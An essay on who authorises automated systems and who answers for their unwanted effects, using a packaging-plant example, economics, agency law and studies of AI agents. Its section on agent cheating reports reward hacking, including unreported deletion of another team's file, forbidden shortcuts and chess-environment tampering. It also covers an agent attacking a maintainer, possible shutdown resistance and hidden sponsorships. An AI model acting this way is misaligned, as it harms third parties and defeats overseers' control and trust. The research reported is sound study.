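# Authority and accountability for automated systems that cause large unwanted effects

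## What do authorisation, control and accountability mean for an automated system?

Authority over an automated system is the right to decide what it may do. Accountability for it is the duty to explain what it did to someone who can ask questions and impose consequences. With most machines, the people with authority have been easy to identify and hold accountable. A crane driver moves a load where an employer says to put it, and if it lands on a parked car, the car's owner knows whom to contact. This is harder with software that chooses its own steps. Trading programs, benefit-fraud detectors, self-driving cars and AI agents (AI systems that plan and take actions with tools, without approval of each step) all take actions that no person individually chose, and some of those actions hurt people. Economics, law, political science and moral philosophy all address who should have a say in such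 cases and who should be held responsible, but much of this literature developed from the study of human subordinates.

An optimising system searches for the actions that score best on a target somebody has given it. Suppose a company that makes cardboard packaging runs its plant with planning software from an outside firm. The software can order paperboard and ink, schedule the production lines, and sell boxes left over from regular orders on an online exchange. On a Friday afternoon the production manager sets it the target of maximising units shipped. Nobody approves individual orders, because the company bought the software to spare people that work. By Saturday noon the system has bought all the paperboard that three regional suppliers had in stock. It runs every line through both nights and sells the surplus boxes at a thin margin. The printing lines need washing between runs, and the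 extra runs produce more inky water than the plant's tank can hold, so the overflow goes into the river. On Monday a pharmacy wholesaler can't buy boxes anywhere nearby, and a fish farm downstream has lost its trout.

Nothing malfunctioned. Every order stayed under the spending limit, every sale covered its costs, and units shipped hit a record.

### Four positions

Asking who was "in charge" that weekend gets nowhere, because the phrase covers several positions at once.

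Authorisation is permission from someone entitled to give it. The operations director was entitled to permit purchases and sales, and did so in the spring when she signed off on the software. She couldn't have permitted the overflow, because discharges into the river need a permit from the environmental regulator, and the plant's permit didn't cover this one.

Actual control lay with other people. (Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision.) The production manager typed in the target. Months earlier, engineers at the software firm had chosen which quantities the planning model would track, and these did not include the level of the wash-water tank. On Saturday night the only person in a position to intervene was a shift supervisor, who could stop the lines but had no login for cancelling orders.

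The shareholders gained, as did the manager, whose bonus depends on units shipped, and the suppliers, who sold all their stock at list price. The company must answer for what happened to the river, regardless of who did the typing, because it holds the discharge permit.

The table compares the plant with a workshop whose owner does everything, and with a version of the same plant in which the software firm's own technicians run the system remotely for a fee per box.

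| Position | One-person workshop | The packaging plant | The plant, with the software firm running the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| May authorise the output | Owner, within the permit | Operations director for trade, regulator for discharges | Operations director for trade, regulator for discharges |
| Controls it in fact | Owner | Production manager and night supervisor, within limits the engineers built in | The software firm's technicians |
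| Gains from it | Owner | Shareholders, production manager, suppliers | Shareholders, suppliers, software firm |
| Must answer for the river | Owner | The company | The company |

In the last column, control has moved to another firm, but the company is still accountable. It has to explain the behaviour of a system that it can't adjust and perhaps can't inspect, while the firm that can adjust the system is paid for every box.

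### The parties around the system

The software firm is the developer, the organisation that builds or trains the system. The packaging company is the deployer, the organisation that puts the system to work for its own purposes. The production manager is the user, who gives the system its task, and the night supervisor is the overseer, whose job is to watch, approve or stop it. The fish farm and the pharmacy wholesaler are third parties, because they were affected by the weekend's events but did not build, deploy or use the software. The term isn't limited to victims, so it also covers the suppliers.

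One organisation can fill several of these roles. For example, a bank that writes its own trading software is both developer and deployer. When consumers use an automated system, different parties usually fill the roles. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, observe that the person an AI agent supposedly serves is seldom the one who programmed or deployed it. Developers, platforms and advertisers, which they call "shadow principals", may all shape what the agent pursues. For example, a shopping assistant might favour one retailer's goods, and the shopper may have no way to notice. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, include the difficulty of determining who the principal is in their list of problems that earlier research found with such systems.

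There is no consensus definition of an AI "agent", as Singapore's government acknowledged in a January 2026 governance framework quoted by Raji and Bashir. The framework instead describes features these systems commonly share: they plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal the user has defined. The planning system at the plant has these features, so it is an AI agent in that sense. It is not an agent in the older sense used by economists and lawyers, which is a person or firm that does a task for someone else.

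### Delegation, and who it leaves out

Economists model delegation as a relation between a principal and an agent who does a task on the principal's behalf. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, define the relation as a contract that gives the agent some power to make decisions. They reason that if both sides look after their own interests, the agent will not always do what is best for the principal. The principal can pay to watch and restrain the agent, and the agent can pay to give guarantees, but some loss remains after both have spent what is worth spending. Jensen and Meckling call the sum of these three amounts agency costs. For the packaging company, they would include the night supervisor's wages, whatever the software firm spends on backing a warranty, and the profit lost on weekends when the system plans badly.

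The difficulty comes from unequal information, and *The Economics of Agency* (Arrow, 1984) names two forms of it. In the hidden-action form, the principal can't see what the agent does. The principal announces a rule s(x) that sets the agent's fee according to an observable result x, and the agent then chooses an action a. The result depends partly on a and partly on luck, so x is a random variable whose distribution shifts with a. Without luck, the principal could infer a from x, and the problem would disappear. The packaging company has this problem with the software firm. It sees how many boxes leave the plant, but a busy month may reflect careful engineering or just strong demand.

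With hidden information, by contrast, the principal may see the action but can't tell whether it was the right one, because the principal lacks some observation that the agent relied on. Arrow's example is a planned economy in which each factory knows its own capacity and has reason to understate it to the planners, since a modest quota is easier to meet. At the plant, the company can read every purchase order in the log but can't easily judge them, because the system based them on thousands of stock levels and prices that no employee has looked at.

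Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, applies this analysis to AI agents and finds both information gaps, one before a task is delegated and one after. A buyer can't easily tell in advance whether a general-purpose assistant will manage a specialised business task. Afterwards, it may be just as hard to tell whether the assistant did the task well and by decent means. The two problems tend to occur together, because a goal that is hard to quantify beforehand is usually hard to measure later.

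The third ingredient is diverging aims, which fits software less closely. A hired manager may want an easy life or a bigger office. A planning system has no such wishes in the sense that Jensen and Meckling assume. It departs from the company's aims because its target, "units shipped", is only a proxy for them. Kolt still treats this gap as an agency problem, which seems right as far as the principal's exposure goes. The usual remedies for human agents, which are pay, supervision and the threat of penalties, carry over less well. Kolt points out that AI agents do not by default value money or freedom, so fines and prison do not deter them, and that monitoring them closely is expensive when they act faster and at larger scale than people can follow. Designing them to value money or freedom could backfire by giving them interests that conflict with their user's or a reason to resist being shut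 down. The fee rule s(x) therefore influences the software firm, which can lose a contract, but not the software itself.

The damage to the river, h(a), also depends on the action, but it appears in neither the agent's fee nor the principal's returns. Suppose the company solved its agency problem completely, so that the software firm and the system did exactly what the company would have chosen with full information. The trout would still not affect that choice unless the company had to pay for the damage. The basic problem leaves out third parties such as the fish farm because the theory concerns how faithfully the agent serves the principal. Kolt makes the same complaint about research that aims to have one AI agent reliably pursue one person's goals. An AI agent running an online shop could serve its owner faithfully and still buy stock whose production does egregious environmental damage.

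Arrow applied the terms more broadly, counting the driver who causes a collision as an agent and the injured person as the principal. He did the same with a polluter and society, while granting that this was an odd use of language. The comparison makes some sense because the victim, like an employer, sees the damage but can't see how much care the other party took. But in the simplest version of Arrow's model, the principal sets the payoff rule before the agent acts. The fish farm set no rule for the packaging plant. A legislature, a regulator or a court has to do that on its behalf, which is a matter of accountability rather than delegation.

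### Answering to someone

Most writers on AI accountability now use a definition from Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of the European Union's institutions. It defines accountability as "a relationship between an actor and a forum". The actor must explain and justify to the forum what it did. The forum may question the explanation and then judge it, and the actor can face consequences if the judgement is unfavourable. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an auditor, a professional body or a single journalist.

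In the plant's case, the relation has three stages. First, the regulator demands the tank readings and the order log, and the company must hand them over with an explanation. The regulator then questions that explanation, asking why a model that schedules printing runs ignored the water they produce. Finally, it passes judgement, and a fine may follow. Scholars had disagreed over whether the definition should include that last stage. Bovens sided with those who include it because the possibility of a penalty, even if nobody ever imposes it, distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. He chose the milder word "consequences" because an ombudsman often has no power to punish but can still get people redress.

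This narrow definition excludes things that often pass for accountability. A company that posts its logs on a website is being transparent, which may help a forum do its work, but no one in particular is questioning the company. An operations director who cuts the system's spending limit is exercising control rather than accountability. Bovens holds that accountability is one form of control among many, since orders, budgets and incentives direct conduct beforehand without requiring anyone to justify anything.

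It helps third parties that the forum need not be the principal. The regulator didn't hire the packaging company and takes no share of its profits, yet it can make the company explain itself. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (2025) makes a similar separation for hospitals, treating principal, agent and forum as roles that different organisations perform. The drawback is that an actor may face several forums with different standards. A court would ask whether the discharge was lawful, an engineers' association would ask whether the design was competent, and the residents along the river would probably apply another standard.

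The planning system itself is hard to treat as the actor. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies a test much like Bovens's directly to AI and finds that too often people cannot question it, discuss its answers with it or sanction it. Current AI agents can produce an explanation on request, so they look closer to meeting the first two parts of the test than they did, although the explanation may not match what went on inside the system. Sanctions remain the main obstacle, because nobody can usefully sue an AI agent or put it in prison. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) compares the duty to answer with a company directorship, which institutions confer on those they expect to be able to perform the role, not on the basis of expertise alone. It concludes that if people direct their demands at the software, there is nothing there that can be held accountable.

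Nguyen and colleagues' worked example is an AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source system, that attacked the maintainer of a software project after the maintainer rejected a code change it had submitted. The agent used an invented human identity and its operator could not be identified, so the only visible actor was the agent, which couldn't answer for what it had done. They assessed the case using 20 diagnostic questions and found 17 of the 20 conditions that they think make accountability unachievable. They picked the case because it was striking and did the scoring themselves, so the count shows that such a void can occur but not how often. They call accountability unachievable when no effort to establish it can succeed while the arrangement stays as it is. A rule that every AI agent must carry the name of a reachable operator would change the arrangement.

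Blame is narrower than accountability. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, adopt the philosopher Joel Feinberg's account, in which a person is to blame for a harm when that person caused it through some faulty act. Suppose the night supervisor silenced a tank alarm and ignored it. She may be to blame. The operations director, asleep at home, may have done nothing wrong, but the regulator can still require her to come in and explain. Cooper and colleagues note that institutions often make people accountable because of their rank, wealth or ability to give an explanation. They also think that being to blame is almost always enough to make someone accountable.

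Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or put it right, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that writers frequently confuse it with responsibility as a whole. Either can exist without the other. Where the law imposes strict liability, the company must compensate the fish farm for its trout even if everyone at the plant took reasonable care. An engineer at the software firm who noticed that the model ignored the tank and said nothing deserves some blame but may never pay anything, particularly if the licence terms disclaim all responsibility for losses. The company's insurer may end up paying for the trout, but it doesn't have to explain to anyone what happened that weekend.

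## Why does a system pursuing a target cause harm nobody asked for?

The manager of the packaging plant asked for more units shipped, and pursuing that target also polluted a river. Economists studying pay explained this kind of outcome well before AI agents were a concern. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while critics expected them to neglect whatever the tests left out, such as curiosity and clear writing. Both could be right, because a bonus increases effort and also directs it toward whatever earns the bonus.

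### When only one task pays

Suppose a press operator at the plant divides her effort between running the press (t₁) and looking after it and its wash water (t₂). Her effort has a personal cost C(t₁, t₂), and she earns a flat wage plus α₁ for each unit of the first task and α₂ for each unit of the second. If she does some of both, her best choice satisfies

α₁ = C₁(t₁, t₂) and α₂ = C₂(t₁, t₂),

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs to her of a little more effort on each task. In words, she adds effort to a task until the last bit costs her as much as it earns.

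Now suppose an hour on either task tires her the same amount. Then C₁ equals C₂, and both conditions can hold only if α₁ equals α₂. But the plant counts boxes and has no measure of care, so α₂ is zero. Any bonus for boxes therefore leads her to put all her effort into running the press.

If the neglected task is essential, the bonus can wipe out the plant's entire gain. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do some work without a bonus and don't mind how they divide it. Suppose the operator is content to work eight hours for a flat wage, and the plant's gain is √(t₁t₂), where t₁ and t₂ are the hours she spends on each task. On a flat wage she splits her day evenly as asked, and the gain is √(4×4) = 4. With a bonus she may work ten hours, but she spends them all on the press, and the gain is √(10×0) = 0. So the flat wage is better for the plant, even if it can count boxes perfectly.

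Usually the two tasks compete less sharply. If the operator is indifferent to risk and still does some of each, the best bonus is

α₁ = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂/C₂₂).

B₁ and B₂ are the plant's gains from a little more of each task, and the fraction is how much care is lost for each extra unit of press-running. The bonus should equal the value of the extra boxes minus the value of the lost care, which can be negative. If doing more of one task makes the other easier, the fraction is negative and the bonus should be higher than B₁.

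Planning software doesn't get tired, but its tasks still compete for press hours and tank space. The flat wage has no obvious equivalent, though. An operator without a bonus will still look after the press because somebody asked her to, whereas a planning system without a target has no basis for choosing a plan. AI agents built on language models fall somewhere in between. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) point out that training makes these agents better at inferring what a request left unsaid. Riedl and Desai also think that in any sufficiently complex setting it is impractical, if not impossible, to list every constraint.

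Two other remedies from the 1991 model apply better here. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that restrictions can substitute for rewards where performance is hard to measure, and that easily measured tasks should go to one worker and the rest to another. The plant could install an automatic stop for when the tank is full, or have someone with no stake in shipments look after the tank.

### Three plans for a weekend

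Suppose the planning system can choose among three plans, with harm measured in the same units as output.

| Plan | Units shipped | Harm | Units minus harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 120 | 5 | 115 |
| C | 150 | 200 | −50 |

A target that counts only units selects C. Someone who counted both columns would choose B, accepting a little harm for 20 more units.

An older version of the software might have found only A and B. It would have picked B, and the manager would have concluded that "units shipped" was a good target. An upgraded version that also finds C would pick C, which raises the score from 120 to 150 and lowers the real result from 115 to −50, although nobody changed the target.

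If one feasible plan in a thousand resembles C, a system that examines ten plans at random has about a 1% chance of finding one. At a thousand plans the chance is 63%, and at ten thousand it is above 99.9%. Real optimising systems search for high scores instead of sampling at random, so they would probably find one sooner, provided that harmful plans score well. Waiting for the tank to drain takes press time, and many other precautions also use up something the target counts, so plans that skip them can score higher. A wider search would do no damage if every plan that polluted the river also slowed the presses.

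The manager could change the target to units minus λ times harm. Plan B then scores highest for any λ between about 0.16 and 4, so the manager could underrate the harm sixfold, or overrate it almost fourfold, and still get the right plan. The serious mistake is to leave the harm out altogether, and to avoid it somebody has to think of the tank and put a sensor in it.

It also requires somebody to care about the harm, because plan C is still the company's best financial option if the fish farm bears all of it.

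### Prices that no one agreed on

Pricing software can create a conflict of that sort, since a price that suits the seller may hurt the buyer. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated markets in which programs repeatedly set prices against each other. The programs used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which each program estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge in a given situation. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another, and updates the estimate based on the resulting profit.

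The programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. They punished a price cut with a temporary price war, then gradually returned to high prices, which made undercutting unprofitable. Calvano and colleagues got the same result when they varied the number of sellers, made costs or demand unequal, and added uncertainty. *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, a follow-up by Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, tested a market where sellers observe each other less clearly. Price wars also broke out there after a drop in demand, but the programs still learned to collude given enough time.

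A simulation can't establish that real sellers' software does this. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, looked for the effect at German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of buyers, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Profit margins rose at adopting stations with local competitors but not at those without. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted. The 2020 working version put that increase at 28% and found that it took about a year to begin. The inferred adoption dates are a weakness. I put more weight on the comparison between stations with and without competitors than on the 28%, because better demand forecasting alone should have raised margins at both.

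The case against RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords, was closer to a traditional cartel case. The US Justice Department sued in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage private data about their leases and that the software used it to keep rents up. Under a settlement announced in November 2025, RealPage agreed to stop using competitors' current non-public data to recommend rents, to train its models only on data at least a year old, and to accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing and paid no penalty to the government.

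Those terms deal with shared data, which the simulated programs did not need. American price-fixing law requires an agreement between competitors, and two programs that separately learned to keep prices high provide little evidence of one. Buyers could therefore pay more, and sellers profit, without anyone breaking that law.

### Feeds ranked for engagement

Social-media companies can measure clicks, replies and viewing time far more easily than whether users are glad they looked. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for 806 users in February 2023 with the posts those users would have seen in chronological order. Among political posts, 62% of those the ranking chose expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and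 46% were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38%. Users did not prefer the political posts that the ranking chose.

Whether such feeds change people's attitudes is less clear. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to time-ordered feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. The users spent much less time on the platforms, but the researchers detected no significant change in political polarisation. The time-ordered feeds also contained more political material and more material from untrustworthy sources, so the study compared two imperfect rankings.

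Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) tested a narrower change in *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization*. During the 2024 campaign, a browser extension moved hostile partisan posts up or down in the feeds of 1,256 users of X, formerly Twitter. Ten days of this shifted feelings towards the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale. So there is fairly good evidence that ranking for engagement promotes hostile material, but the measured effects on attitudes are small. In the table's terms, this looks more like plan B than plan C, at least for political attitudes over a few months.

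### How often AI agents cheat

Researchers can test AI agents directly for this behaviour, which they call reward hacking, meaning passing a task's checks in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, reports how often 20 models do this on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, the scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one scenario, an AI agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion, which left that team in the same position as the fish farm.

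OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order of the best few models doesn't mean much, but the gap between them and the worst is too large to be noise. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

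Better search makes harmful shortcuts easier to find, but a developer can evidently make a model less likely to take them. Some of the most capable models cheat least, and Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. A low rate doesn't necessarily mean a low risk, however. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) that more capable models could find cheats that do more harm and are harder to detect, even if they cheat no more often.

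AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. All five took forbidden shortcuts, and when asked afterwards, they described this as wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The testers had not prompted any model to cheat. AISI treats the measured rates of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cases.

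How often a model reward hacks also depends on where it works. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 AI agents built on six frontier models. The agents solved programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. They could submit the correct code anyway or report the fault, but their instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the faulty test.

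Of the AI agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team instructions, which explained that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When agents working alone were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, and when it was left out of the team instructions, only 4 of 68 did. The sentence described how the scoring worked but gave no permission to break the rule.

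Teammates' examples had a stronger effect. Of the AI agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not always stop others from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 AI agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. In networks of 256 AI agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

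I wouldn't read the 94% as a forecast for real workplaces, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. In the networks, all 3,055 AI agents followed the rule on a second problem. But the comparison between working alone and in a team is experimental, and it used the same models and the same rule. It matters for accountability because a developer that tests its model working alone could honestly report a low rate of cheating to a deployer whose shared records then produce a high one.

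### Foreseeing the type without foreseeing the act

Nobody at the packaging plant predicted that the planning system would overflow the wash-water tank on a Saturday night. But a well-informed manager could have predicted this type of harm, in which the system pushed something its target didn't cover past a limit.

Courts have long drawn a similar distinction. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. The House of Lords ruled in his favour because burns from a lamp were an obvious danger, even though no one could have expected the explosion.

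This type of problem is now publicly documented in AI agents. NIST, the US standards agency, has catalogued ways they cheat on evaluations, such as looking up information that wouldn't be available in the real situation the test imitates. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 user reports of AI agents misbehaving, 121 of which an automated classifier rated as severe. The reports are unverified and don't include a count of runs without incident, so they can't show how often agents misbehave. They do make it hard for a company to claim it didn't know about the problem.

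A regulator can therefore ask the packaging company what it did about side effects in general, even if it accepts that the flood itself was a surprise. For example, it can ask whether anyone listed the quantities that the target left out, or capped the ones that could hurt outsiders. But the type of harm has to be narrow enough to suggest a precaution. If the type is "something may go wrong", then everything is foreseeable and the test is useless. "By-products that the planning model doesn't track" is narrow enough, because the company can respond by listing its by-products.

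The precaution also has to work. A general prohibition may not, since Vaid's AI agents cheated despite one. Specific warnings worked better. After one agent had cheated, 61 of 80 agents cheated when no warning was given. A teammate's message naming the faulty test and the rule cut this to 12, and a second message cut it to 2. But somebody has to spot the flaw before they can give a specific warning. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants detectable loopholes in computer tasks to measure whether instructions can also prevent exploits their writers didn't anticipate.

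### Are these just software defects?

A sceptic could say that these cases are all just bugs. The plant's planning model lacked a variable, and Vaid's experiments had a broken test. Programmers have always written incomplete specifications, and companies already know how to find the faults, fix them and compensate customers. On this view, AI agents need better testing but no new thinking about accountability.

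Some automated disasters come from a faulty part that could have been removed. The trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012, for example, came from obsolete code left on a server, and removing the code would have prevented them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes a chess experiment in which it is harder to say what to remove. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, told OpenAI's o3 model to win against a chess program that it couldn't beat, and in 88% of runs o3 tampered with the game's environment. Protecting the file that stored the board would have blocked one way of tampering and left the model searching for others. Upgrading the system also has a different effect in the two cases. A better computer running Knight's old code would have made the same mistake faster, but a better planner given the same target as its predecessor finds new mistakes to make.

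The sceptic has an important point, though. The tendency to cheat can be measured and, in Gray Swan's figures, varies widely between products, so the developer of a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs can't present this as an unavoidable feature of AI. People can reasonably ask why it released the model, much as they can ask a carmaker about weak brakes. But calling the problem a defect is misleading if it implies that there must be one faulty component and that its maker should answer for everything. In Vaid's teams, the developer had shaped the model's tendencies, whoever set up the team had written the sentence about acceptance, and other AI agents had filled the record with examples. At the plant, the engineers left out the tank, but the manager chose "units shipped".

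## Who authorises what an automated system does, and how far does the authorisation reach?

The packaging plant's operations director approved the planning software in the spring. The software then bought all the paperboard three suppliers had in stock. She had never considered that possibility, so it is hard to say whether her approval covered it. If a human buyer had done the same, a court would have turned to the law of agency, the rules for when one person acts for another. American courts often consult the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the case law.

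Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that bought a dozen eggs for $31.43, including taxes and fees. Suppose the shopper had asked an AI agent to "find me the cheapest dozen eggs I can get delivered today". The agent had access to her grocery account, which held her card details, and placed the order. Suppose instead that she had given the same instruction to a human assistant, who placed the same order.

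### Did the shopper authorise the eggs?

The assistant's actual authority comes from what the shopper said and did, as the assistant reasonably understood it. Her words give it express authority to find eggs. It also has implied authority to do whatever it reasonably thinks the task requires. In an example from Riedl and Desai, an agent told to send a document overnight can choose which courier to use. If the principal sets a limit of $100 and the agent spends $150, the agent may have to pay the extra $50.

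The assistant would have implied authority to look through the shops and fill a basket, but its authority to pay is less certain. Someone who says "find me a taxi" wants a taxi to come, but someone who says "find me a flat" doesn't want a signed lease. An assistant would have a good case for paying if it had bought the principal's groceries every week on similar instructions, but not if it was new. The price matters too. Kolt explains that an agent must make a reasonable inference about what the principal wants, and sometimes has to ask. The answer can also change with circumstances. Riedl and Desai imagine the same errand just after an outbreak of bird flu, when the agent has to weigh a high price against going without a staple food.

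Apparent authority protects the shop if something the shopper did, such as giving the assistant her login, led the shop to reasonably believe that the assistant had authority to buy. The shopper must then pay even if the assistant had no actual authority, and she would have to recover the money from the assistant. The assistant's own assurances to the shop would not be enough to create apparent authority.

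This fits an AI agent loosely, because the shop sees an order from the shopper's account and may not know that an agent was acting for her. But nearly every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which programs can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. So the shop would have a good argument for payment either way.

The shopper can also approve the purchase afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. If she reads the receipt and then eats the eggs, her conduct probably counts as consent, and the law treats the order as though she had authorised it from the start. She has to know the important facts, so eating the eggs before she learns the price doesn't count. She can't keep the eggs and reject the delivery fee, because ratification covers the whole transaction.

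Besides staying within their authority, agents owe their principal several duties:

- **Loyalty.** The assistant must not choose a shop because it pays a commission.
- **Care.** The assistant must be as competent and diligent as others who do such work, which would include noticing a large delivery charge.
- **Obedience.** The assistant must follow the shopper's lawful instructions.
- **Disclosure.** The assistant must tell her what she would want to know, including that the eggs will cost $31.

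A human assistant who broke one of these duties could owe the shopper compensation, but an AI agent could not, because under the Restatement an agent must consent to the relationship and be able to hold rights and obligations, as a person, organisation or government can. We can therefore use the rules to decide whether the shopper has to pay the shop, but if she does, she can't recover the money from the agent as she normally would.

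### Kolt's case against the usual controls

Kolt, a legal scholar at the Hebrew University, thinks agency law is still a useful guide to what AI agents should do, but that it is difficult to make them do it. Principals control human agents through incentives, monitoring and enforcement, and Kolt argues that all three work poorly on software.

Financial incentives have little effect on software that isn't motivated by money, and in Kolt's view they also address the wrong problem. A bonus might correct the motives of a chief executive who enriches himself at the shareholders' expense, but a customer-service AI agent that misstates company policy in an unfamiliar situation lacks competence, which a bonus won't supply. That view now looks only partly right, because many of Vaid's AI agents cheated when they could have followed their instructions. Their cheating resembles disloyalty more than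 incompetence, although paying them wouldn't have helped.

Monitoring human agents is already difficult, because people often hire an agent for skills they lack. The speed and scale of AI agents make it harder. Kolt, drawing on the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price, adds that asking people to check systems built to outperform people is circular. A second AI agent could keep up with the first, but it might have the same faults, and people who trusted it would be less likely to notice them. Monitoring also only detects problems, so an alert on the shopper's phone would tell her about the eggs after the purchase.

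Enforcement means dismissing the agent, imposing a legal penalty or damaging its reputation. Dismissal can be expensive if a business has come to depend on an AI agent, and Kolt warns that some agents might resist being shut down. Software has no reputation to protect, but its developer does. Kolt acknowledges an argument by Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira that producers may be very sensitive to reputational harm and could train their systems accordingly. For example, Gray Swan's table of cheating rates can embarrass Google over the behaviour of Gemini 3.8 Flash.

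So Kolt's argument is strongest against applying these controls to the software itself. Some of Kolt's suggestions are demands on the companies behind it. One is to presume that an AI agent acted disloyally unless there is an explanation of how its actions served the user. Another is to train AI agents to be uncertain about what the user wants, so that they ask more often. That would probably have prevented the egg purchase, but a shopper who has to answer many questions might save little effort by using an agent.

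### Is there an agent at all?

Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that the analogy between AI agents and legal agents fails before the question of control arises. Agency law assumes one principal and one agent, but an AI agent's conduct depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the company that built the application, and the user who typed the request. The user has no contract with most of these companies and can't see or change what they contributed. Cheong and colleagues think none of these companies individually fits the legal role of agent.

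They also find that AI agents can't perform the duties. On loyalty, they cite tests of 23 language models by Wu and colleagues (2026), in which most models recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. On disclosure, they report that the amount of text a model processes for the same coding task can vary thirtyfold between runs, and that models' advance estimates of it are too low. An AI agent therefore can't reliably estimate its own cost. The duty of care needs a standard of competent work, which human professions have built up through licensing exams, malpractice cases and codes of conduct. AI agents have benchmarks, but a court can't use a benchmark score to determine how careful an agent should have been. Obedience requires knowing who is giving the orders, but an AI agent processes its user's request and a stranger's email in the same way.

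These are good reasons not to place legal duties on software, but weaker reasons to think that nobody could bear them. Human agents also have employers, and suppliers who offer them commissions, and the law handles this by treating each relationship as a separate one between two parties, as Cheong and colleagues acknowledge. The company that runs the shopping assistant is a legal person with assets, and it can agree to act for the shopper. A legislature could also impose duties of loyalty and disclosure on it directly. Cheong and colleagues cite a precedent, the US Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which imposes such duties on advisory firms.

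In practice, their position is close to Kolt's, since both want the companies to carry obligations. A harder case is a provider that licensed its model from another company and can't tell why the model favours one shop. Cheong and colleagues would divide duties along the supply chain and require a defendant that controls the relevant evidence to disprove fault. That would help the shopper more than a ruling on whether her assistant is an agent.

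They also warn against wanting an AI agent to be too loyal to its user. An agent that ignored its developer's safety rules to please its user would be dangerous to everyone else. Developers therefore have to decide whose instructions take priority.

### How two developers rank instructions

Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. It names three kinds of "principal": Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Claude should generally trust them in that order, though not unconditionally. A business can narrow what Claude does for users, for example by limiting it to questions about groceries, but it can't turn Claude against users' basic interests. When Claude finds instructions in a document, a search result or a shared email, it should treat them as information, not orders.

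The constitution also covers AI agents that direct other AI agents. If an agent passes on an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message only as a report that somebody approved, and check it before doing anything consequential. This closely resembles the rule that an agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have it.

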